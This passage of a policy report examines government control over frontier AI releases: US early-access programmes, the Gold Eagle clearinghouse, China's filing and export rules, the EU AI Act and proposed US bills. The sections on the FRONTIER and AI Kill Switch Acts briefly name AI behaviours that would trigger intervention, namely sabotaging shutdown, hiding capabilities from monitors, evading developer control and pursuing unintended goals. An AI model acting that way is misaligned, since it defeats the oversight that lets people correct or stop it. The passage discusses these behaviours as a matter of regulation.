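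OpenAI's Daybreak reaches operators by more routes. In June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*, OpenAI continued the limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. It also let security firms in a partner programme build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, so a small waterworks could benefit without dealing with OpenAI. Firms apply to OpenAI, which decides whether their work is a good fit and helps them build in safeguards. More than 30 open-source projects, including the programming language Python, signed up for help turning security findings into fixes.

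In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. State and local governments, infrastructure operators, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers can ask to take part. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that the company wants recipients to use the support within six months and gives priority to organisations with few resources. OpenAI sets its own prices, so providing the access may cost it much less than $1 billion.

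OpenAI has also been meeting utilities. Participants in the second meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and together they serve more than half of the American population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure counts utilities that attended. It does not show how many use the tools.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

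The June executive order covers early access in sections 2 and 3. Section 3 has developers and officials choose trusted partners together but does not specify who decides if they disagree. Section 2, in the Federal Register text, directs CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to help infrastructure operators get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which developers would be unlikely to put first on their own lists.

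In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise clients of the law firm Skadden that companies outside the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and may find it harder to become trusted partners.

CNBC's report of 17 July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, described government control well beyond joint selection. Two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could have the newest models. The report's more specific claims, each from a single source, were that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving recipients, and that future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026)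 presents that approval as already in force.

The White House's denial, that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases, covers the choice of partners only if "scope" includes it.

Events in June support the broader claim. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 26 June came with a list of the organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5, and Altman told his staff that officials were approving GPT-5.6 customers one by one. The claim about Gold Eagle is weaker. The order deals with the clearinghouse and the choice of partners in different sections, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* treats them as separate processes, though the same officials could handle both. CNBC also questioned the future of Glasswing and Daybreak, yet in September OpenAI was expanding Daybreak and inviting utilities to approach it directly. That invitation concerned an existing programme,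 so it is poor evidence about who picks the first recipients of a new model.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House has not published the list of trusted partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials only remove names from a company's list or also add their own. Adding names would reduce the company's control more than a veto does, because the company would have to serve customers it had not chosen.

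### Gold Eagle

When many defenders use similar models, they find the same flaws and send maintainers duplicate reports. The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would prevent this duplication, check that reported flaws were real and decide which to repair first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

Accounts differ slightly on who runs the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. A legal guide from September, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), describes the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data,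 according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the administration also declined to name the participating companies.

Reports of flaws come in through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs in partnership with the government. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can report a flaw there, anonymously or under their own name. People who leave contact details can join the discussion with the software's maker. Government and industry engineers sort the reports by urgency and work on repairs, and the site then publishes the flaws and suggested remedies. The timing of publication matters because a description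 that appears before operators have installed the repair also helps attackers.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one. The White House (2026) says the programme uses the government's existing powers and resources, and promises "speed and scale never seen before". Its announcement gives no count of flaws received or repaired, and none appears to have followed. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. That would help the manufacturer with hundreds of reports waiting, but the water company would still have no night when it could stop its pumps to make repairs.

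GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts the system enough to share its findings. A report of an unrepaired flaw can show an attacker how to break in, so a company will want to know who can read it and whether anyone can use it against the company in court. At the launch, the main legal protections for sharing such information ran only until 30 September 2026, so a company deciding in July whether to join could not count on them after that date.

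### Safety conditions and protected data centres

Choosing who gets a model, as the June order provides, is separate from setting safety conditions for its use. For example, a regulator can require safeguards on any AI that helps run a waterworks while leaving the operator free to choose the model.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In finance, the Act covers credit scoring but does not specifically list payment systems. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and operators also have duties.

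These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, operators can introduce such systems without meeting them, though other safety law still applies. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Using Mythos to search a waterworks' code would therefore probably not count as high-risk, but letting a model control the water pressure probably would.

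The state can also treat the AI industry as infrastructure. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which entitles them to more government help in preparing for and recovering from attacks and power cuts. EU law goes further and requires larger data-centre and cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Neither gives officials a say over which models run in the data centres or who may use those models. An AI developer could welcome this status, since it brings protection and perhaps priority for electricity, but it would also give a later government a reason to ask more of the developer.

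### Whether dependence leads to control

Many people expect that once a power grid or payment system relies on an AI model, the government will want guarantees of continued service and a say over the model's withdrawal. Electricity offers a precedent. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, days before its owner planned to close it, and later renewed the order. The company still owned the plant but could no longer decide when to close it. The department used an emergency power over electricity supply that would not apply to an AI developer.

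The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is closer to the case of AI because it covers banks' dependence on outside computing services. If such a service supports a critical function, the contract must require the supplier to keep it running for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. European supervisors can also inspect suppliers on which many financial firms depend, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can make a bank stop using one of these suppliers. A bank that relied on Claude for a critical function would need the same kind of contract, which would guarantee continuity without giving the state any authority over the model itself.

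Critical infrastructure can also depend on a product without the state gaining much control over it. Banks and utilities have relied on Windows for decades, yet Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025 on a timetable it set itself. Customers had years of notice and could move to another version. A government has more reason to step in when a service could end suddenly and has no replacement.

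Glasswing and Daybreak users search code for flaws and do not depend on AI to keep water and electricity flowing. When the Commerce Department's export controls took Mythos 5 away, they lost a valuable tool, but water and electricity services continued. If a model balanced supply and demand on a grid from minute to minute, its sudden withdrawal could cause a blackout unless operators had a tested way of running the grid without it.

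For such a model, a government could ask for guarantees that vary widely in strength. A long notice period would still let the developer withdraw the model eventually. The developer could promise to keep an old version running. It could also deposit the weights with a third party that would release them if the company collapsed, though this would reduce its control over its most valuable asset. If the developer needed official consent to withdraw the model, the state would have part of the decision over release. In June the government claimed the power to stop a model's release, whereas this rule would let it keep a model on the market against the developer's wishes.

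A continuity guarantee would have to bind the government as well as the AI provider. Commerce gave Anthropic hours at most to take its models down. If a power grid had depended on Fable, the shutdown might have caused a worse emergency than the jailbreak. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the episode could persuade foreign governments and companies not to build their future on American AI. A foreign operator would also need a promise from Washington, which a contract with Anthropic cannot provide.

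### Favouritism in choosing recipients

Early access has commercial value, so whoever chooses the recipients also decides which firms get this advantage. A bank that repairs its systems first is a harder target than its rivals for a while, and a security firm with the newest model can win customers from a firm without it.

Developers are not neutral in choosing who gets early access, because they sell to some of the applicants. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major enterprise customers among the early recipients. This can be defensible, since big customers may also run the most important systems.

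When the government chooses who gets access, a political interest replaces the commercial one. The Center for American Progress worries about secret favours to the president's party, though no such case is known. The visible preference so far has been for large American organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that they were the first to get Mythos 5 back. In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. A government may reasonably protect its own country first, but much infrastructure software is used in more than one country. If the manufacturer in the water example were German, refusing it early access would leave its American customers exposed as well.

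Officials would choose more fairly if they considered how many people an organisation's failure would harm and how many others its repairs would protect. The second criterion favours software makers and open-source projects over individual operators, because one correction from a manufacturer protects every waterworks that installs it, whether or not the operator is on the government's list or supports the government. Banks and utilities that write their own software would still need direct access, so officials would keep some discretion. They have a reason to keep the list secret during a limited release, since it might show attackers which operators had been left out. They could publish it, with the reasons for each choice, once the model was on general release and operators had had time to make their repairs.

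## How China directs its AI companies

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to assess the safety of a generative AI service and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. American officials, by contrast, began reviewing new models in 2026 without a statute that required developers to take part. Several leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are private companies, but the state also influences them through investment, computing power, Communist Party branches and control over foreign deals.

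### From safety assessment to filing

The main legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must assess and file any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every general chatbot. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's guide to Chinese AI regulation, traces this test to 2022 rules on algorithms that recommend content, such as short videos.

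The developer starts with the training data, and a national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the steps. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before collecting anything from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the developer samples it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer can't use the source. The developer samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters what is left. Using personal information requires the person's consent.

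The developer then tests the model with a bank of questions likely to draw out risky answers, and repeats the test after every update. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others, so a developer can't pass by making it avoid every awkward subject. An earlier document, issued in 2024 by the committee behind the standard, required a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

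CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* mentions risks that are familiar outside China, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Other risks are political, and the Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity.

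The developer then sends its assessment and supporting documents to the cyberspace office of its province. Officials there check the file and may test the model before the CAC makes the final decision. A company that only builds a product on another company's filed model usually has a lighter duty to register with the province. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), filing in Beijing took two months on average by February 2026, after the city began to guide applicants one by one. The city had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in the country.

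The 2022 rules let providers file an algorithm up to ten working days after launch, but for public chatbots, regulators treat a completed filing as a condition of launching. This allows the CAC to block the release of a model to the Chinese public, but does not give it the power to order a release.

Under the Interim Measures, officials can warn a provider that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem, and suspend the service if it refuses or if the breach is serious. Other laws add fines and, for crimes, prosecution. Enforcement is frequent. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that by July 2026 the CAC had taken action in one campaign against more than 14,000 AI products, which can mean anything from a warning to removal, and had removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

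The data rules are probably harder to enforce than the duty to file. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The standard is also formally only recommended, and its force comes from its use in filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

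### Dangerous capabilities and published weights

The 90% test checks the content of a model's sampled answers, not what the model could help someone do. A model that was very good at breaking into computer networks could pass if those answers were acceptable. The American review under the June executive order is almost the reverse, since it selects models by their cyber capabilities alone.

The Interim Measures also exempt research and development, and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer can start a training run without a filing, and its staff can use the finished model for months before the developer files it.

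At least as worded, the standard does not cover a developer that only uploads weights for others to download. It defines a service as the provision of generated content to the public, and a provider as someone who offers it through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means. The duty falls on whoever uses the weights to offer a public service in China, even one that runs entirely on a phone. In July the CAC announced the filing of seven such services.

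China's filing requirement does not apply to model weights used abroad. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its political censorship and published the result, and Chinese officials could not prevent it. But the rules can still affect the weights that developers publish, because a developer that also wants to run an app in China has good reason to train one model for both purposes.

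### Money, Party branches and computing power

State investment can give the Chinese government a lot of influence over a company or very little. In 2021 a state investor backed by the CAC bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such a stake, often called a golden share, is worth little as an investment but gives the state a say in the company's decisions. The government apparently gained no such power from its larger investment in DeepSeek in June 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led that funding round of 50 billion yuan, of which 30 billion came from large institutional investors, including the government. He kept full voting control, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news.

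The Chinese Communist Party has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever three or more Party members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major questions. The branch in a private firm carries out Party policy and is supposed to guide the firm and see that it obeys the law, but it has no formal right to decide what the firm sells. It is hard to judge from outside how much a branch influences a model launch, because anything its secretary said informally would leave no record.

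Computing power may matter more, because Chinese developers don't have enough of it and city governments subsidise it. A notice from Shanghai, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), offers vouchers for renting computing power, using another company's model and buying training data. It favours fields such as self-driving cars, robots, finance and health care. Companies can apply directly, or their supplier can apply for them through a city platform that coordinates computing resources. Developers that don't like the conditions can pay the full price, so the vouchers influence what companies build but don't let officials decide it.

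China's fifteenth five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, goes further in the same direction. According to The Cairo Review, it provides for government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, the evaluation of models, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity. It also calls for managing AI's risks over a model's whole life. The agency that supervises the central government's enterprises is pressing them to invest in computing power and support open-source projects. This makes state enterprises both suppliers and customers of the private developers.

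If national dispatch ever came to mean that officials assigned scarce chips to particular companies, the state could in effect decide who trains large models without introducing a new licence. For now, developers still deal with much of the shortage themselves. They have adapted their work to it, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), though this takes engineers' time because models need reworking to run on Chinese chips. Large technology firms are also increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 chips directly, despite American export controls, ETO reports. Beijing wants the industry to become self-reliant, but companies evidently still prefer foreign chips when they can get them.

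### Foreign buyers and overseas release

The Chinese government intervened much more bluntly when the American company Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had begun in China and moved to Singapore. The Chinese authorities opened an investigation and took four months to unwind the deal, according to *The Manus Fallout Highlights Structural Problems in China's Industrial Policy Ecosystem* (2026). About a month later the State Council, China's cabinet, announced new rules on cross-border technology deals. The rules took effect on 1 July 2026 and, according to the Thai newspaper The Nation, give officials a legal basis for undoing a foreign transaction they consider a national security risk, even after it has been completed.

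Officials then turned to the models themselves. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models, a month after Washington imposed them on Anthropic. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), by the American think tank FDD, describes a growing concern in Beijing about the cyber capabilities of Chinese models that conflicts with the policy of spreading open models around the world.

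The proposal came on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. Six would be banned outright. They include certain tools for generating malicious code, and models offered as a service after training on what the state classes as "core data". The other 17 would need a licence. Among them is the core technology of the largest models, including their weights and source code. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), from a law firm, gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

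- the developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computing power. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold. The third is the vaguest because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

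For a model above one of these thresholds, the consequences would depend on how it reached foreign users.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model over the internet | Not an export |
| The developer installs it on its own servers abroad | An export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on another company's servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
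| The developer sells or licenses the weights to a foreign company | An export that needs a licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Outside the controls once the weights are public |

The first row is the opposite of the American position in June, when the Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's models as an export.

The last row leaves a gap, because weights are not yet public when a developer first publishes them. The ministry proposes to cover this with automatic licensing for open-source development, which would let an export go ahead as soon as the company had registered it, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-controlled newspaper Global Times. If officials do grant these licences automatically, they will get notice of an open release but no power to veto it, though they would need to change very little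 to gain that power.

The ministry says the controls will keep AI safe and under human control, and points to attacks on infrastructure and government systems. ChinaTalk reads the restrictions on the largest models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. The draft supports this reading, since a model could rank in the top ten because many people use it or because its developer trained it cheaply, and neither makes it dangerous. The bans on tools for cyberattacks fit the ministry's explanation better.

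Part of the package already binds companies. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that this includes licensing weights for use abroad. They must also register when a foreign party gains ownership or control of the technology, as with Manus. The restrictions themselves were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared.

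### What DeepSeek still decides

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, shows how these powers combine in a single company. If it wants to build a successor to its current models, no official has to approve the training run. Its engineers choose the design, but they have to make it fit the chips they can obtain and keep the required records of their data.

To offer a model in a Chinese app, DeepSeek has to carry out the assessment, complete the filing and keep the answers within the content rules. It has so far been mostly free to decide whether to publish a model's weights, though that may be changing. None of its models had reached 2 trillion parameters by October, but ChinaTalk expects the next generation to do so, and points out that the draft gives developers a reason to publish such models before the rules become final.

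| Decision right | Who held it at DeepSeek in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether to train | DeepSeek, within the limits of its computing power |
| Whether to release | DeepSeek proposes a public service in China and the CAC can refuse; DeepSeek decides on publishing weights |
| To whom | DeepSeek, with registration before it exports any listed technology |
| For which uses | DeepSeek and its customers, within the content rules |
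| Who holds the weights | DeepSeek, and anyone who has downloaded the published ones |
| Who appoints the managers | Liang, through his voting control |
| Who takes the profits | The owners, who now include state investors |

On paper, DeepSeek has kept more of these rights than many Americans would expect. But the table records only formal authority, so a private request from an official would not appear in it. Liang could hardly treat such a request like one from an ordinary shareholder, because the government that invests in his company also decides whether his app stays online.

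### Work for the Chinese military

An essay in the Cairo Review claims there is no evidence that China's AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use. The essay cites no procurement data, and research on Chinese military contracts supports only part of the claim.

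*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, examined thousands of AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many of the others were fairly young private companies that reported no state ownership.

The essay's claim holds up better for the few companies that build China's frontier models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek. A tender that names a model shows that the army wants to use it, but not that the developer has agreed to help. The army can download published weights and hire another company to install them, possibly without DeepSeek's knowledge. Claude Gov, by contrast, exists because Anthropic built it for the American government.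 An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, but the American government has published no proof. The Chinese military also keeps many contracts secret, so the lack of public evidence only weakly supports the essay's claim.

The missing contract may not matter much for control. The Pentagon had to negotiate with Anthropic because only Anthropic could supply Claude. But any developer that publishes its weights, in China or elsewhere, gives up its veto over military use.

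### Why Beijing might not need to nationalise

The Cairo Review argues that China has little reason to seize its AI companies because it can already do so much to direct them. Filing requirements, data rules, state customers and the supply of computing power let officials influence a company without buying it. Seizure would also do harm, because the best developers depend on talented engineers, foreign users, fast product cycles and freedom to experiment. A state-run laboratory that lost its researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to chips. The essay cites official policy, such as the 2025 law promising support for private business, as a sign that Beijing knows this. It uses the term "state steering" in preference to nationalisation.

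Some scholars of Chinese business would doubt that China's private AI companies are very independent of the state. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that large private firms in China resemble state-owned ones in their access to markets, their subsidies, their closeness to officials and their part in carrying out government policy, so ownership reveals little about a firm's independence. *Party-State Capitalism in China* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2021) describes a Party that increasingly puts its own political security first and expects private companies to serve it. On this account, Beijing does not need to nationalise AI companies because they already do what it wants.

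The two sides agree about what powers the state has but disagree about how often it has to use them. The Manus affair offers evidence for both views. The founders moved abroad and agreed to sell to an American company, which firms under close control are unlikely to do, but the authorities were then able to reverse the sale. The published record suggests that the companies have real independence in what they build and how they sell it, but very little once Beijing decides that an issue concerns national security. Neither *Beyond Ownership* nor *Party-State Capitalism in China* covers frontier AI, where the state also needs results that it cannot get just by ordering them.

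The Cairo Review's essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A company or model becomes strategically indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
2. A model plays a part in a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, social unrest, or the uncontrolled spread of politically sensitive information.
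3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten the supply of computing power.
4. American or allied developers cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
5. The state loses control over computing power, for example because developers use data centres or investors abroad in ways it finds unacceptable.

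The fourth is perhaps the most important, according to the essay. Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing would first tighten licensing, require companies to give the government access, control the allocation of computing power, limit overseas access and give managers direct instructions. It would formally take over a company only if all this failed, or if one firm became both essential and impossible to manage.

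Events in 2026 fit this order so far. Anthropic's Mythos arguably met the first half of the fourth condition, and the Manus sale raised the worry about foreign capital in the fifth. Beijing responded by cancelling a deal, issuing new rules and drafting an export list, but it did not take over any company. The conditions are the essay's own inference, not announced policy, and these mild tests are weak evidence of what Beijing would do in a war over Taiwan. In such a crisis, a company that had to follow direct instructions, admit officials and accept whatever chips they assigned would lose control of its training, releases and customers. Its owners would keep little more than their shares and the profits, so the difference between steering and nationalisation would matter mainly to investors.

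China relies more than the United States does on powers that exist before an emergency. A Chinese developer can look up the 90% pass rate before it trains a model, but an American developer cannot look up the level on the NSA's benchmark that makes a model subject to review. In June, Washington had to improvise its response to Fable from export law, telephone calls and a letter that gave no reasons. China's system is more predictable, but nobody can know in advance which list of the world's ten best models the Ministry of Commerce will use. The Cairo Review sees the danger for China in gradually adding too many duties, each of which makes the work slower and less attractive to the engineers it depends on. For the United States, it sees the danger in leaving developers largely to themselves until a crisis makes the government act hastily and on doubtful legal grounds.

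## Release rules set by law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act lets officials take a frontier model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The American government stopped Anthropic's models in June without a statute written for the purpose, and several members of Congress want to replace such ad hoc action with fixed rules.

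### The EU's rules for the largest models

The AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their misuse or failure could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception.

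The American bill closest to the EU's rules sets its computing-power threshold at ten times the EU's. According to ChinaTalk's October figures, the largest Chinese model would exceed the EU threshold but not the American one.

Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document how they built them, give information to companies that build products on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders.

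A 2025 code of practice sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give the Commission a report on a model's risks around the time of its release. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other harms. Meta refused to sign, which the law allows if a provider can show that it complies in some other way.

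The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission would normally begin by asking a provider for documents. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, including its source code if necessary.

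The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the rules. If the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. Its strongest measure is to require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding.

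The Act describes these measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. So can a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, supplies misleading information or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

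Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under the EU rules, a provider that has carried out its own tests and met its other duties can launch a model without the European Commission's prior approval, whereas a Chinese developer has to complete its filing before it can offer a public chatbot. The Commission may know that a model is coming, since the duty to notify can arise during training, but it has to find a reason to intervene.

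As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model under these powers. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because four months is a short time for a procedure that begins with requests for documents. The powers may also influence companies without being formally used, since a company facing a possible fine of more than a billion euros has good reason to answer an informal question.

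Of the seven decision rights, the Commission has a veto over release, which it can use after a launch and only within the EU. It cannot order a developer to stop training a model or to withdraw one from the US market. A developer that dislikes the rules can keep its model out of Europe, though it would lose a large market.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning.

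The bill's duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to let a licensed private body assess whether its precautions are good enough. About five companies would be in this group, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum.

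According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. The developer would get an expedited hearing and could challenge the order in court.

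The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. But the bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", which leaves the Secretary to judge how close the danger has to be.

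Section 8 is broader than the EU's powers because it covers development and internal use. If a Secretary suspended a training run, that would be a veto over the first decision right, which neither the June export order nor the White House reviews affected.

In November Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

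The other main change is to the July bill's proposed ban on states imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan's summary of 19 November replaces this ban with a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November, so the July version remains the fullest guide to the emergency power.

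### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company sells access to them and earns at least $500 million a year from them.

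The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, could order a company to use this ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One example is unintended model behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Even without such harm, an incident would qualify if a model sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut down, hid a capability from those monitoring it, or pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

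An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder steps such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A waterworks that relied on a model might therefore get time to switch to a backup, which Fable's users did not get in June.

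The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time, and if the Secretary did not decide in time, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. That court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under one of two statutes. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so one that survived the appeals could last indefinitely.

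| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of the rules or a systemic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| What the order can stop | Availability in the EU | Development, deployment or internal use | Operation of the model and access to it |
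| First chance to object | Optional dialogue beforehand | Expedited hearing | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days |
| Court | EU courts | Federal court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

### What the states add

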